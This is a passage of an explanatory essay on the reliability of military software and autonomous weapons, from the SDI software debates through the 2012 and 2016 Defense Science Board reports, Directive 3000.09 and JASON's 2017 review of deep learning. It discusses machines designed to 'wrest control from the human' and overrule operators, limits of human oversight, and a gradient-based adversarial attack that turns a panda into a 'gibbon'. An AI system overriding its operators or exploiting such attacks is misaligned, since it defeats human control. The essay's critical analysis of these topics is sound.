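The panel also warned that operating systems can seem to work perfectly under a light load and fail under a heavy one. A full Soviet attack would load every battle group heavily and simultaneously. Loose coordination answered part of Parnas's argument because it would stop many errors from spreading. It did less to address his first premise, because ignorance of the enemy's weapons would affect every group at once.

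### What a human commander could control

The Eastport panel thought human intervention was necessary to control strategic forces, though a purely defensive force might need less of it than an offensive one. It denied that independent battle groups would escape control. Designers could make it as hard for one group to get permission to fire as for the entire system, and a commander could arm only some groups, depending on the size of the attack. The panel also thought better sensors might give leaders more time to decide, since a warning need not trigger an automatic response.

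All these remarks concern permission to start. A commander who had given permission would still have had little chance to notice that the program was targeting decoys, work out why, and correct it before the warheads arrived. Parnas's fourth premise concerns this part of controllability, which the panel did not restore.

The Office of Technology Assessment said that people accept imperfect software in nuclear power stations, subways and autopilots partly because they put their final trust in a human operator. It said a missile defense would leave so little time for an operator to intervene that people would have to trust the system itself.

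### McCarthy's objection

John McCarthy, the Stanford computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence," thought the critics were claiming scientific authority for a political view. In *Computing for SDI*, a draft dated July 28, 1985, he wrote that no law of computer science prevented anyone from verifying even the most complex programs. He argued that engineers could test the software in simulated battles harsher than any they expected, prove parts of it correct mathematically, and have a computer check the proofs. He added that the enemy's decoys would also depend on programs that were hard to debug, and that a defense did not have to be perfect to deter an attack.

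His best example was AT&T's electronic switching software, which he said had worked when the company turned it on, although nobody had tested it from end to end. The July draft put the software's size at roughly 10 million instructions. *Statement on SDI* (1985), dated ten days later, put it at close to 50 million lines.

McCarthy was right that computer science sets no maximum size for a correct program. This rebuts critics, including some he quoted, who said the software was impossible in principle. But a program can be correct without anyone having good grounds to believe it, so the narrower claim about confidence still stands. The telephone example is also weaker than it looks, because callers were not trying to defeat the network. The Office of Technology Assessment found that the long-distance network had become highly dependable only after extensive use and modification, which Parnas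 said missile defense could not have.

McCarthy argued that the software's requirements were still unknown, because the Pentagon had not yet chosen its sensors and weapons, so nobody could call the software infeasible. Parnas saw the unknown requirements as a reason for doubt, especially since the enemy would determine some of them and could keep them secret until the attack.

His point about deterrence was stronger, because how much confidence a country needs in a defense depends on the defense's purpose. According to Adams, Parnas took Reagan's speech to mean a defense that would let both sides eliminate their nuclear arsenals, while Cohen thought any progress toward missile defense would be a major accomplishment. A 10 percent chance of total failure would be a terrible risk for a country that had given up its own missiles and relied on the defense instead. The same chance might be tolerable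 if the defense were meant to make Soviet planners less sure of success, since they could not count on it failing. Parnas had judged the software against the President's stated goal, but by 1988 the SDI office was proposing a much more limited first system.

### Congress's analysts and the Heritage Foundation

Congress had asked the Office of Technology Assessment for an independent judgment of missile defense, including its software. The office's advisory panel included both Parnas and Charles Seitz, who had assembled the Eastport report, but the office alone was responsible for the conclusions. It delivered a classified version in August 1987. After months of argument with the Pentagon over secrecy, it published the report in May 1988 without the last three chapters, which covered Soviet countermeasures and attacks on the defense itself.

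The office found a "significant probability" that the system would fail catastrophically in its first use in a real war. It gave no number for this probability but explained that "significant" meant large enough to take seriously. It defined catastrophic failure, admittedly arbitrarily, as performance at or below 10 percent of what designers expected, such as stopping 1,000 warheads instead of 10,000. The finding was an expert judgment based on experience with other large programs.

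Parnas had suggested measuring trustworthiness as the chance that an unacceptable flaw remained after testing, for example less than one in 1,000. To estimate that chance, engineers have to test a random sample of the situations the program might face and be able to recognize a disastrous result. This requires knowing what the enemy might do, and for missile defense that information was not available.

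The office also concluded that no existing system was an adequate model. The nearest precedent was a defense against warheads in their final descent, such as SAFEGUARD, which engineers had tested by firing one or two missiles at a time toward it at Kwajalein in the Pacific. SDI officials replied that the software problems were manageable and that adequate testing would be possible. They added that the military had deployed the Minuteman missile and the Navy's Aegis ship defense without complete tests.

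Some newspapers overstated the finding. The Los Angeles Times' *Panel Says ‘Star Wars’ Wouldn’t Work* reported that the office had concluded the system "likely would" fail catastrophically. The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* (1989), by the defense consultant Robert Jarrell, corrected this reading and then disputed the finding itself. Jarrell argued that critics had imagined one giant program in a central computer, when the Pentagon already preferred the Eastport panel's decentralized approach. He pointed to Brilliant Pebbles, a plan for thousands of small interceptor satellites that could each find and ram a missile with little central guidance. Private estimates put the code it would need at only about 700,000 lines.

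Smaller programs are easier to write and test, so this was an improvement on the designs of 1985. But thousands of interceptors running the same program would share its flaws. Jarrell also overstated the evidence for loose coordination. He applied the panel's 20 percent estimate of the penalty for giving up coordination to the whole defense, although the panel had calculated it only for the boost phase.

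He argued that simulation could provide convincing tests because a computer cannot distinguish a simulated attack from a real one. This makes simulation very good at exposing mistakes in the program, but it cannot show that the simulated attack resembles the one the enemy is planning. He also cited a 1986 experiment in which about a million lines of new code worked perfectly the first time and guided an interceptor into a rocket in space. The task was impressive, but it involved one target instead of thousands.

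Jarrell said a commander would have to authorize the system to open fire and could shut it down. He added that an accidental launch would do little harm because interceptors falling toward the earth would burn up. These were sensible reassurances about the risk of firing by mistake, but they had little bearing on the risk that the defense would miss in a real attack.

His charge of a double standard was harder to dismiss. The United States relied on nuclear missiles that it had never fired in a full-scale attack, and he saw no reason to demand more of a defense. The Eastport panel had partly answered this charge. Crews could test individual missiles, one missile's failure did not normally cause another's, and the country had several kinds of weapon in case an enemy learned to stop one. A defense could meet the same standard only to the extent that its parts were equally independent.

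The Pentagon acted on the argument for decentralization. Jarrell reported that the SDI office had adopted the Eastport approach, and Adams wrote that Brilliant Pebbles had replaced an earlier interceptor in the first-phase design. In 1988 the office also set up a National Test Bed for simulations. The United States never built the full system, so whether it would have worked was never tested in practice.

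### Management or technology

While Congress's analysts were at work, the Defense Science Board (1987) published a broader report on military software. Frederick Brooks, who had criticized DARPA's AI projects in 1984, chaired the task force. Its members were convinced that the major problems were "not technical problems, but management problems". They did not expect any single invention to make programming ten times more productive within a decade, although several together might. They thought the Pentagon needed to change how it bought software, and they asked for no new research initiatives.

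They mainly objected to the rule that officials should write a complete specification before anyone began programming. They wrote that existing policy "essentially forbids" the better practice of building a rough early version, letting users try it and revising the requirements. They wanted the Pentagon to make such prototypes mandatory. A later Defense Science Board task force also blamed management, and attributed most software problems to "undisciplined execution".

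The 1987 task force devoted only one page to missile defense. It called the software problem "monumental" and said it saw no program to address it. It recommended prototypes, simulation and gradual development, and said SDI should concentrate its research on whatever was unique to missile defense. Brooks was more confident than Parnas, and told a Senate subcommittee that he saw no reason why engineers could not use existing methods to build the software SDI required.

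Yet his task force had given Parnas one of the best arguments for his case. Its members believed that no amount of effort or wisdom would let users describe accurately what a large system must do until real operators had tried it in "an operational environment". Better management can arrange that trial for a payroll or logistics system, but a defense against a full nuclear attack could be tried that way only in the war itself. The board's diagnosis was reasonable for military software in general, but by its own reasoning about requirements, better management could not solve this problem for missile defense.

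### What machine-checked proof has changed

In a separate essay, Parnas rejected mathematical proof as a way around the testing problem. Proof seemed promising because it can cover every case that its assumptions allow, while a test covers only one. But the proofs he had seen dealt with programs of well under 500 lines that performed neat mathematical tasks. Long proofs were unreliable because often only their authors read them. The practical methods worked best on programs that did one thing at a time, and nobody knew how to prove that a program would survive unknown equipment failures. SDI also had no specification against which a program could be proved correct.

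Parnas's objections about length and human error are much weaker now, and McCarthy's optimism about computer-checked proof has held up better. In a machine-checked proof, a relatively small program verifies every step, so the proof can be far longer than anyone could read. Researchers have used this method on an operating-system kernel and a compiler, each with thousands of lines of code, and by 2026 AI systems can write many of the proofs themselves. Parnas found it "inconceivable" that anyone could convincingly prove even a small portion of the SDI software correct. Such a proof is now conceivable for well-defined parts, such as the code that controls the release of weapons, which the Eastport panel had already suggested verifying.

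Proof has weakened four of the six premises, the one about size the most and the other three in part. Engineers can prove that a network will keep working if no more than a certain number of its computers fail, or that a program will meet its deadlines under a certain load, but an attack may exceed either limit. Proof also reduces the need to test for coding errors, but it does not replace tests of whether the designers understood the battle. The premises about unknown targets and the lack of time for human repair are as strong as they were in 1985.

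Proof has weakened some of the premises, but not the premise that the specification is missing. It has transformed verification, which checks that a system meets its specification. Validation, which checks that the specification meets the real need, is a separate task. In a passage that the Office of Technology Assessment quotes, Brooks observed that even perfect verification can show only that a program meets its specification, and that the hardest part of the work is arriving at a complete and consistent one. An AI system can help by finding contradictions in a specification or suggesting missing cases, but it cannot derive from mathematics what an enemy's decoys will look like. A proof might guarantee that the defense fires at every object matching its description of a warhead, but a warhead disguised as something else would still get through.

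## Autonomy as delegated authority

The Eastport panel had expected a commander to decide whether a missile defense could open fire and then leave the rest to the software. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, the Pentagon made a smaller version of this arrangement routine. Its drones and ground robots did some jobs themselves, such as following a planned route, and people did the others. The Defense Science Board reported on such machines in 2012 and 2016, both times treating autonomy as delegated authority, the narrower of two meanings that JASON would soon distinguish. On this view, the main risks were poor delegation and misplaced trust.

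### The 2012 definition

Officials had asked a Defense Science Board task force how the military could use autonomy "more aggressively", what might make autonomous systems vulnerable and what was holding them back. The task force's report, *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), defined autonomy as a capability that lets some action of a system be automatic or, within programmed boundaries, "self-governing". Whatever people delegated to the machine counted as autonomous. The report noted that engineers had first used the word for the spinning governor that regulated a steam engine.

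The task force wanted the definition to dispel a fear that it thought was slowing adoption. The press and some military leaders pictured computers "making independent decisions and taking uncontrolled action". The task force replied that no system is fully autonomous, just as no soldier is. It said that designers set the limits of a machine's independence and that people supervise every autonomous system "at some level".

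The statement that people supervise these systems "at some level" offers little reassurance because it is true of almost any machine. Someone who launched a vehicle a month ago and cannot contact it is arguably still supervising it in that sense. The task force also called the worries misperceptions, yet it reported good reasons for them. No unmanned autonomous system had formally completed operational testing before the military fielded it, and troops often first learned to use one in combat.

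### Why the task force rejected numbered levels

The military services had spent a lot of time and money defining "levels of autonomy". Most of these definitions went back to the engineer Thomas Sheridan, who in early work for NASA had listed the ways a person and a computer might share a task. Sheridan wanted a vocabulary for describing what was happening at a given moment, but Pentagon planners used the levels as goals and expected each new vehicle to reach a higher one than the last.

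The task force objected that a mission consists of many functions running at once, and that people and computers can divide each one differently. A drone may hold its own altitude while a pilot steers the camera and a commander picks the target, so no single number describes its autonomy. The division of work also changes between takeoff and landing.

The task force thought the autonomy levels had done practical harm. Program managers trying to reach the next level paid for functions inside the vehicle and neglected the displays and tools that would show an operator what it was doing, so extra staff had to fill the gaps. The task force told the Pentagon to abandon levels altogether.

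In their place it offered a "reference framework" for designers to examine a system in three ways. First, they should decide which mental tasks a person should do and which a computer should do for each rank of user, from the person operating the vehicle and its sensors up to the mission commander. Second, they should do the same for each phase of the mission. Third, they should examine five trade-offs in which extra autonomy could improve one part of a system and damage another.

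| Trade-off | Benefit | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Best results in expected conditions, or resilience in unexpected ones | More precision where engineers understand the situation | Brittleness |
| Following a plan efficiently, or checking thoroughly that it still fits | Better use of computing power | The system stays locked into a wrong plan |
| Central or distributed decisions | The right rank takes each action | High cost of coordination |
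| Local detail or the wider view | Detail where users want it | Data overload and slower decisions |
| Short-term or long-term goals | Operators can manage risk to suit the mission | People and machines stop working well together |

The framework was a list of questions that made designers state who would do what, a choice they had often made without noticing. It gave program managers no limit for acceptable brittleness, and the task force admitted that the Pentagon still needed a formal measure of brittleness.

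### Problems in the field

The examples came mostly from the Predator, an unmanned aircraft that the military had rushed into service and then armed. Planners had expected to keep 20 patrols in the air for reconnaissance, but demand grew to 85 around the clock. The task force found that a single patrol often needed 170 people. At that rate, 85 patrols would need about 14,450 people.

Output from the Predator's cameras led to a 30 percent increase in the number of analysts, yet only 5 percent of the data reached soldiers on foot. The services were also neglecting simple forms of autonomy that already worked. The task force linked 30 percent of the Predator's operating costs to manual takeoff and landing.

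Misplaced trust had also led to deaths from friendly fire, which the task force linked to "new failure paths" in more autonomous systems, citing research on the Patriot air defense missile. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews shot down a British and an American aircraft after the system had classified them as missiles, killing three airmen. Each time, the person supervising the system had seconds to decide and little basis for doubting the computer. These deaths are hard to reconcile with the claim that human supervision should reassure commanders.

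### The "tipping point" of 2016

The Defense Science Board returned to autonomy because the under secretary for acquisition asked it in November 2014 what stood in the way of "greater operational use of autonomy". Its *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016), led by Ruth David and Paul Nielsen, defined autonomy as the result of "delegation of a decision to an authorized entity" that may act within specific boundaries. An autonomous system had to be able to compose and choose between courses of action. The study classed machines that follow fixed rules with no deviation, such as the steam-engine governor, as merely automated.

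The group concluded that autonomy had reached a "tipping point" in value and that the Pentagon had to adopt it faster, partly because adversaries could buy the same technology. It conceded that the tipping point was "difficult to quantify". Most of its evidence came from business. Payment companies were screening more than 1,200 card transactions a second and spotting fraud within 10 milliseconds, and mining companies ran trucks that steered around obstacles.

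The members explained why this evidence might not apply to the military. A company can rearrange a warehouse to suit its robots, leave the hard cases to people and assume that nobody is trying to defeat the system, but a military unit often can't do any of these things. The Pentagon already had more than 11,000 unmanned aircraft, about 40 percent of its fleet, but people operated the vast majority of its unmanned systems by remote control.

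Ten years later, the claim looks right about drones but premature about autonomy. In *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande estimated that drones conduct roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides in Ukraine. They added that nobody had yet fielded a drone that could carry out a whole mission by itself, although Russia had come closest.

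### Barriers to trust

David and Nielsen's group considered trust the central obstacle. It wanted commanders to have calibrated trust, which means relying on a system about as much as its performance warrants. Too much trust leads people to use a system where it will fail, and too little leads them not to use it at all.

The Defense Science Board study names six barriers. A machine may sense and reason so differently from a person that its human partners cannot understand it. It may not detect that ice is forming on its wing, that someone is sending it false satellite-navigation signals, or that conditions no longer match its designers' assumptions. People may be unable to see what it is doing, predict what it will do next, redirect it, or reconstruct its reasoning afterwards. Slow interfaces may prevent people and machines from working together in combat. A system that learns may change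 so much after testing that its test results no longer apply.

The remaining barrier was that people and machines might not understand each other's goals. The group pointed to airliner accidents in the 1990s, including some in which the crew was trying to stay on course for a landing while the flight computer was commanding a climb to abort it. Better training helped, but the members thought future machines would also need more information about their operators' goals.

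The group was blunter about redirecting a system than the board had been in 1984. It said that when something went wrong, "as it will sooner or later", a person or another machine had to be able to intervene, correct the action or end it in time, which is close to a full statement of controllability.

Two other parts of the study complicate this view. In discussing cybersecurity, the members wrote that designers might let a machine "wrest control from the human" if it believed it knew best, was protecting someone's safety or had received contradictory orders. They found it curious that people would call such a machine "out of control", a phrase they considered "literally correct, but emotionally loaded". The study's diagram of human oversight also shows a supervisor permitting actions outside the system's designed constraints to take advantage of opportunities. There can be good reasons for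 either arrangement. It is easy to justify, for example, an aircraft that overrides a command to fly into a mountain. But the members did not say whether the operator or the machine should prevail when an operator tries to stop a machine designed with the ability to overrule its operator.

### The envelope of competence

The group's most practical demand was that people be able to tell "straightforwardly" whether a deployed system is working reliably and within its "envelope of competence", the range of conditions it can handle. They must also be able to act if it is not.

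The simplest method is to program limits, such as a maximum wind speed, into the system and raise an alarm when one is exceeded. The group preferred to add a simulator that runs alongside the real system. A robot could test each command in simulation before carrying it out, and reject any that would break its operating rules. Operators could also consult a record of the machine's training and experience, much as they would judge a new colleague by rank and service history, and rehearse missions with it.

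All this works best for limits that someone can list in advance. The group recognized that the boundaries of competence depend on the situation and may shift. A machine that misreads its surroundings may also misjudge whether it is competent in them, because both judgments use the same sensors and often the same assumptions. An alarm is also of limited use if the operator has been busy with something else. The members acknowledged that people have a "well documented" inability to take over a complex problem suddenly from automation and diagnose it correctly. They hoped that machines able to explain themselves would help.

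The group's own technology forecast did not list observability, the ability to redirect a system, or "trust calibration under defined conditions" as available in 2016. The group thought all three were likely in the near term, and that "understanding intent" "may be available long term". It was therefore asking the Pentagon to speed up adoption before the Pentagon had the tools commanders would need to judge when to trust the systems.

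### Systems that keep learning

The envelope changes when software keeps learning after deployment. The study group asked how anyone could verify that such systems were "learning the right things", and it judged the Pentagon's existing test methods inadequate. Testers normally check a finished product against known correct answers, but a learning system is never quite finished, and its best answer may change with experience. An enemy could exploit this learning by staging misleading situations that "mis-train" the system.

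The group proposed testing throughout a system's life, beginning with supply planning. In that field, testers can measure whether the right parts arrived on time, experts can easily judge a plan, and users can return to the previous version if an update causes problems. Supply planning was a sound choice for a first experiment, but also a convenient one, because strike missions offer few of these advantages. Nobody can undo an attack, and it may take weeks to find out whom it hit.

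The members described two options for combat and left the choice to future designers. A machine could keep learning during a mission within set bounds, or it could stop learning before deployment and carry out only the behavior it had practiced. The second option keeps test results valid for longer. The members also suggested that research on testing might start from the way the military qualifies people, since "humans serve as good models of learning systems that we have trust in." The comparison is shaky because instructors can evaluate a new pilot partly from their experience with many other pilots, who tend to make similar mistakes, and they had no such experience with learning machines.

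### Did the board examine catastrophic failure?

Aftergood (2016) wrote for the Federation of American Scientists that the board had not considered catastrophic failures "in any depth".

The study's chapter on trust and its pages on testing largely support his view. The members acknowledged "potential perils" and "high-regret outcomes", and they wanted red teams, independent groups that think like an enemy, to attack each system at every stage of its development. They warned that a corrupted system might choose the wrong targets or destroy itself. But they did not trace any such failure from cause to consequence, estimate how many weapons might fail together, or ask how long people would need to stop them. They treated scientists' public warnings about autonomous weapons mostly as a threat to public acceptance. Their terms of reference, which concerned the obstacles to wider use, probably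 explain much of this.

The analysis was possible at the time. Four months before the study came out, Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who helped write the department's policy on autonomous weapons, argued that such weapons could be uncontrollable in real conditions, as Markoff (2016) reported in *Report Cites Dangers of Autonomous Weapons*. In his paper for the Center for a New American Security, Scharre assumed a weapon that performs well and obeys the laws of war under most conditions, then examined what happens when it fails. A person who fires each shot can stop after one mistake, whereas an autonomous weapon may repeat the mistake until someone regains control or it runs out of ammunition.

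### A blockade that obeys its orders

The board's definition works least well for a machine that stays within every limit while carrying out a badly specified task. The 2016 study opens with an imagined system of smart mines and undersea vehicles that closes a stretch of sea and can tell fishing boats from "fighting ships". Suppose the Navy builds this system and orders it to operate in a specified area for 30 days without attacking fishing boats. The programmers define a fighting ship as any vessel that travels faster than 25 knots and uses a military type of radar. A coast guard cutter that meets both criteria speeds through the area to reach a sinking trawler, and the system destroys the cutter.

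The system did not malfunction: it stayed within its area and dates, and it spared the trawler. It was also within its envelope of competence, if competence means applying the definition it was given. An internal monitor would have detected no fault. The system's training record might have been excellent, which would have led a well-informed operator to trust it more. The 2012 framework warns about plans that no longer fit the situation, but this plan was wrong from the start, and no change in the situation would have exposed the error. Red teaming is probably the best safeguard in either report, because a good red team might have thought of the cutter beforehand.

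The 2016 group did propose a more ambitious machine, one that infers its commander's intent and departs from its programmed behavior in situations its designers failed to foresee. Such a machine might spare the cutter. It might also misjudge the commander's intent. It would be harder to predict than a machine that followed its orders literally, because the more freedom a machine has to correct bad instructions, the less an operator can tell from its limits what it will do.

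Military officers face this problem whenever they give orders to people. But a lieutenant with the same orders would know what coast guards are for and would probably radio for advice. The task force's comparison between autonomous systems and soldiers omits this shared background, which human delegation depends on.

Periodic contact with the machine would limit the harm. In an October 2016 report on unmanned undersea systems, quoted in FAS (2017), the Defense Science Board wrote that "the ability to communicate periodically" can reduce some of the technical demands and risks of autonomy. If the vehicles enforcing the blockade sent reports every few hours, someone ashore could learn about the first sinking and suspend the rest of the operation. The Navy would have to accept that radio signals might reveal its vehicles' positions. The board's later work on autonomous systems and generative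 AI remains mostly closed to the public.

Delegation is still a useful way to describe the cutter's loss because it directs attention to the people who chose 25 knots. It is weaker as a safeguard because limits on delegated authority prevent only the mistakes that someone foresaw.

### Directive 3000.09

Destroying the cutter would count as a failure under the Pentagon's own rules. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, signed Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, on November 21, 2012. It aims to reduce the likelihood and consequences of failures that lead to an "unintended engagement". The definition, as FAS quoted it, covers force that damages "persons or objects that human operators did not intend" to target. Because the definition depends on what the operators intended, a weapon can cause an unintended engagement while staying within its programming. In this respect the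 directive deals with bad specification better than either of the board's definitions. But it applies only to weapons, so it would not cover the same mistake in planning or supply software.

Under the directive, designers must leave the people who command and operate a weapon room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. Weapons fall into three groups. With a semi-autonomous weapon, a person selects the targets. A human-supervised autonomous weapon selects its own targets, but a person can stop it. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets with no further human action. Some autonomous weapons, such as those that defend ships and bases under human supervision, are exempt from special review. Senior officials must approve the others before development and again before fielding.

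Carter signed the directive four months after the board had told the Pentagon to stop sorting systems into levels. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because the board objected to scales of machine sophistication and the directive's categories depend on what the human does. This difference also makes it hard to credit the board with the policy. The directive centers on human judgment over the use of force, while the task force had written mainly about dividing mental work between people and machines. The 2016 study endorsed the directive's approach and stressed that the directive banned no type of weapon.

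The Department of Defense reissued the directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), on January 25, 2023. The text grew from 15 pages to 24. It gained the department's ethical principles for AI, a flowchart showing which weapons need senior review and a working group to coordinate the process, but no major new limits, according to Breaking Defense. An official told the publication that it was "not a major policy change". Garamone (2023) noted in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* that commanders and operators still had to use such weapons with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war.

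### Human judgment or human control

"Appropriate" is deliberately flexible. American officials have said that the right amount of judgment varies with the weapon and the situation, and the Congressional Research Service (2026) interprets the requirement as broad human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon. The requirement does not include manual control of the weapon. A commander who chose the sea area and the dates for the blockade would have exercised judgment in this sense, though the quality of that judgment would depend on whether anyone had told the commander about the 25 knots.

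Campaigners and several governments prefer the phrase "meaningful human control", which the British organization Article 36 introduced in 2013. Two Dutch government advisory bodies, one on international affairs and the other on international law, adopted it in a joint 2015 report. They defined an autonomous weapon as one whose attack people cannot stop once it has begun. They thought people could still exercise meaningful control over such a weapon through what they called the wider loop, in which people choose the target type, select the weapon, assess the danger to civilians and decide whether to launch.

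In practice this is close to the American position. The main difference is what officials must prove under each phrase. A Pentagon official can meet a standard of "appropriate" judgment by arguing that a particular weapon needs little of it. "Meaningful" control sets a minimum, because a person who approves an attack without understanding the weapon has not meaningfully controlled it. A lawyer could therefore say somewhat more about the cutter under the Dutch version.

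A House of Lords committee went further in its December 2023 report, *Proceed with Caution*. It wanted the British government to ensure human control at all stages of an autonomous weapon's life cycle and to adopt a working definition of such weapons, which Britain lacked. Those stages include design, when someone decides what counts as a fighting ship. That is the right stage to look for a bad specification, though people could still miss it. Like the Pentagon, the committee had to let the necessary degree of control depend on the circumstances.

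### The directive in 2026

On June 5, 2026, the President ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* states that the purpose is to adopt AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities", wording that still treats autonomy as delegated authority. Bondar and Mande note that the memorandum also calls for controllability, which it treats as the ability to monitor a system's outcomes and take corrective action. That is narrower than being able to predict what the system will do.

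In July the update was still pending, and Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argued for tightening the existing terms, which people routinely confused. By then a Senate panel had approved its own rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The 90-day deadline passed on September 3. It is unclear whether the department met it, so the 2023 text remains the latest version available to examine.

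The Pentagon is moving quickly to set up the organization that will use these weapons. Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on September 30, and an internal memo of November 30 set a deadline of October 1, 2027, for its initial operating capability, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The command's approved mission is to build affordable unmanned forces rapidly and win "the cost exchange", meaning that cheap drones should destroy expensive weapons.

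Bondar and Mande want the directive to cover more than drones and missiles. They argue that the important choices are increasingly made in software that combines sensor reports, assigns targets and directs many weapons to them. CSIS would therefore count any agent as an autonomous weapon if it can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it runs inside a missile or in a command center.

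The change would fit the directive's test, which already concerns what a system does. It would still leave out software that proposes targets for a person to approve. Under the current categories, that arrangement is semi-autonomous no matter how many proposals the person has to approve in an hour or how little time there is to check them. The Patriot crews of 2003 were in much the same position.

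## The engineering reliability of learned systems

A commander can't sensibly delegate a task to a machine without knowing roughly what the machine will do. JASON's *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (January 2017) questions whether anyone could know this about neural networks, the programs behind most of that decade's progress in AI. It treats deep learning, the training of large networks on large collections of data, as a technology that had begun to work before anyone knew how to engineer it.

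The sponsor of the JASON study, an assistant secretary of defense, had asked mainly about AGI but had also asked whether people could verify AI agents well enough to trust them. JASON's members heard from researchers, mostly academics, in June and July 2016. Nobody briefed them on the Pentagon's AI projects, so they based their doubts on the technology rather than on the failure of any weapon.

### How a network learns

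A neural network consists of simple units called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies its inputs x₁, x₂ and so on by numbers called weights, and adds a further number called a bias:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

In the most common design of the time, the neuron then outputs z if z is positive and zero otherwise. Without a nonlinear step like this, any stack of layers would be equivalent to a single layer. The first layer receives the data, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture, and the last outputs a score for each possible answer.

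Training sets the network's weights and biases. The computer runs a labeled picture through the network, measures how far the answer is from the label, calculates how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts them all slightly. It repeats this many millions of times. The network that won a leading image-recognition contest in 2012 had about 61 million of these learned numbers, or parameters, and nobody chose their values. A network that recognizes pandas contains no readable rule about pandas, unlike an expert system of 1984, whose rules a non-programmer could read.

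By JASON's figures, the method cut computers' error rate at captioning images from 25 percent in 2011 to about 3 percent in 2015, compared with about 5 percent for people. JASON thought this success had produced a "dogma" among researchers, who built very large networks, trained them on as much data as possible, and did not worry much about why they worked.

### Mary Shaw's three stages

That lack of curiosity is a problem for the military, which has to consider what JASON called the "ilities": reliability, maintainability, verifiability, attackability and similar engineering qualities. A network that scores 97 percent on a test can still be easy to fool and difficult to repair.

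JASON borrowed a three-stage scale from the computer scientist Mary Shaw, who had asked in 1990 whether software engineering was engineering. In her account, a field begins as a craft, practiced by virtuosos and talented amateurs. Once its products sell, it enters a commercial stage, in which skilled workers follow procedures that experience has shown to work. It becomes professional engineering only when it has a science behind it and educated professionals who can analyze designs quantitatively. Compilers, the programs that translate code into machine instructions, had gone through all three stages. JASON placed AI, and deep learning especially, early in the commercial stage.

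Taken alone, the scale gives some reason to expect that deep learning will mature as other software did, but JASON also argued that it might not.

### Why the problem might be intrinsic

JASON distinguished a network's code from its parameters. The code is ordinary software, and programmers can apply ordinary discipline to it if they make the effort. The parameters are harder to deal with because their values depend on the training data, the order in which the computer processed it, and the training method. Two networks trained differently for the same job will have different parameters and will probably disagree about unusual cases.

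Nobody can explain exactly how millions of such numbers produce an answer. JASON concluded that "the response of the network to all possible inputs is unknowable", and most of the trouble with the "ilities" follows from this. An engineer who cannot say how a network will respond to unfamiliar inputs cannot give a firm figure for its reliability or verify that it will always meet a requirement. After an accident, investigators may be unable to explain the error, which makes it difficult to hold anyone accountable. JASON considered this a potential roadblock to military use, especially in lethal systems.

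The members also made a geometric argument. A color picture 1,000 pixels wide and 1,000 high contains 3 million numbers, so it can be treated as one point in a space of 3 million dimensions. Most points in that space look like static. Pictures of animals lie on thin, tangled surfaces within it, and training has to draw the boundaries between different animals from a tiny sample of points. The network still gives an answer for every point, including those that resemble nothing in its training data.

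### The panda and the gibbon

JASON illustrated the danger with an example from Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy, then at Google. Their network classed a photograph as a panda with 57.7 percent confidence. They calculated the gradient, which shows for each number in the picture whether raising or lowering it would increase the network's error. Then they moved every number a tiny distance in the harmful direction:

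altered picture = original picture + 0.007 × (direction of the gradient)

The pattern of changes looks like colored static. The network classed the pattern alone as a nematode, a kind of worm, with 8.2 percent confidence. When the researchers added it to the photograph with a weight of 0.007, people could see no difference, but the network classed the altered picture as a gibbon with 99.3 percent confidence, much higher than its confidence in the correct answer for the original.

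Such a small change can have a large effect because there are so many inputs. If a neuron's weights have an average size of 0.01 (an illustrative figure) and every input moves by 0.007 in the direction that raises the neuron's total, the total rises by 0.007 × 0.01 × the number of inputs. With 100 inputs the rise is 0.007, which hardly matters. With 3 million inputs it is 210, enough to outweigh what the picture shows.

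JASON concluded that in a space with so many dimensions "there will always be pockets which are misclassified". Goodfellow and his coauthors had found, more worryingly, that the errors filled broad regions, not isolated pockets, and that a picture altered to fool one network often fooled another trained separately. An enemy could therefore practice on its own network without stealing the Pentagon's. A backup network might also fail together with the main one, much as copies of a missile defense program would have shared its flaws.

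The evidence also doesn't support the word "always". Human vision takes in high-dimensional data too, yet people do not mistake this panda for a gibbon, so high dimension alone cannot make such errors inevitable. They must depend on something about how these networks learn, which better methods might change.

### Two diagnoses in one report

"Unknowable" also needs qualification, because a computer can calculate a network's response to any particular picture exactly. Nobody can check every possible picture, but Parnas made the same complaint about ordinary programs in 1985. The important differences between networks and ordinary programs are in how they can be corrected and specified. Programmers can divide an ordinary program into parts with separate purposes and correct a mistake in one of them, whereas a network uses the same parameters for many answers, so retraining it to fix one error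 may create others. Engineers turned to learning from examples because nobody can write a complete specification of what a panda looks like.

The JASON report is inconsistent about how fundamental the problem is. Its fourth chapter suggests that the nature of networks may make the "ilities" "intrinsically difficult" to achieve. Its formal findings say only that deep networks are "immature" in this respect, and its answer to the sponsor's question about verification uses the same word. An official who believed the fourth chapter might have kept networks out of some weapons until somebody found a way around the difficulty, while one who read only the findings would have paid for research and waited.

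In line with its milder diagnosis, JASON recommended that the Pentagon support a discipline of AI engineering and concentrate on the "ilities". It did not propose excluding networks from any use, although it had called mistakes like misclassifying the panda "likely intolerable" in defense systems. FAS picked up the stronger passages in its summary that month, which described the difficulty of validating AI applications as a major obstacle to adopting them.

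### The remaining 20 percent

JASON noted that meeting 80 percent of a need is a good start and sometimes enough for a commercial product, but that many military uses also require the remaining 20 percent, which covers unusual cases. These percentages are a rule of thumb.

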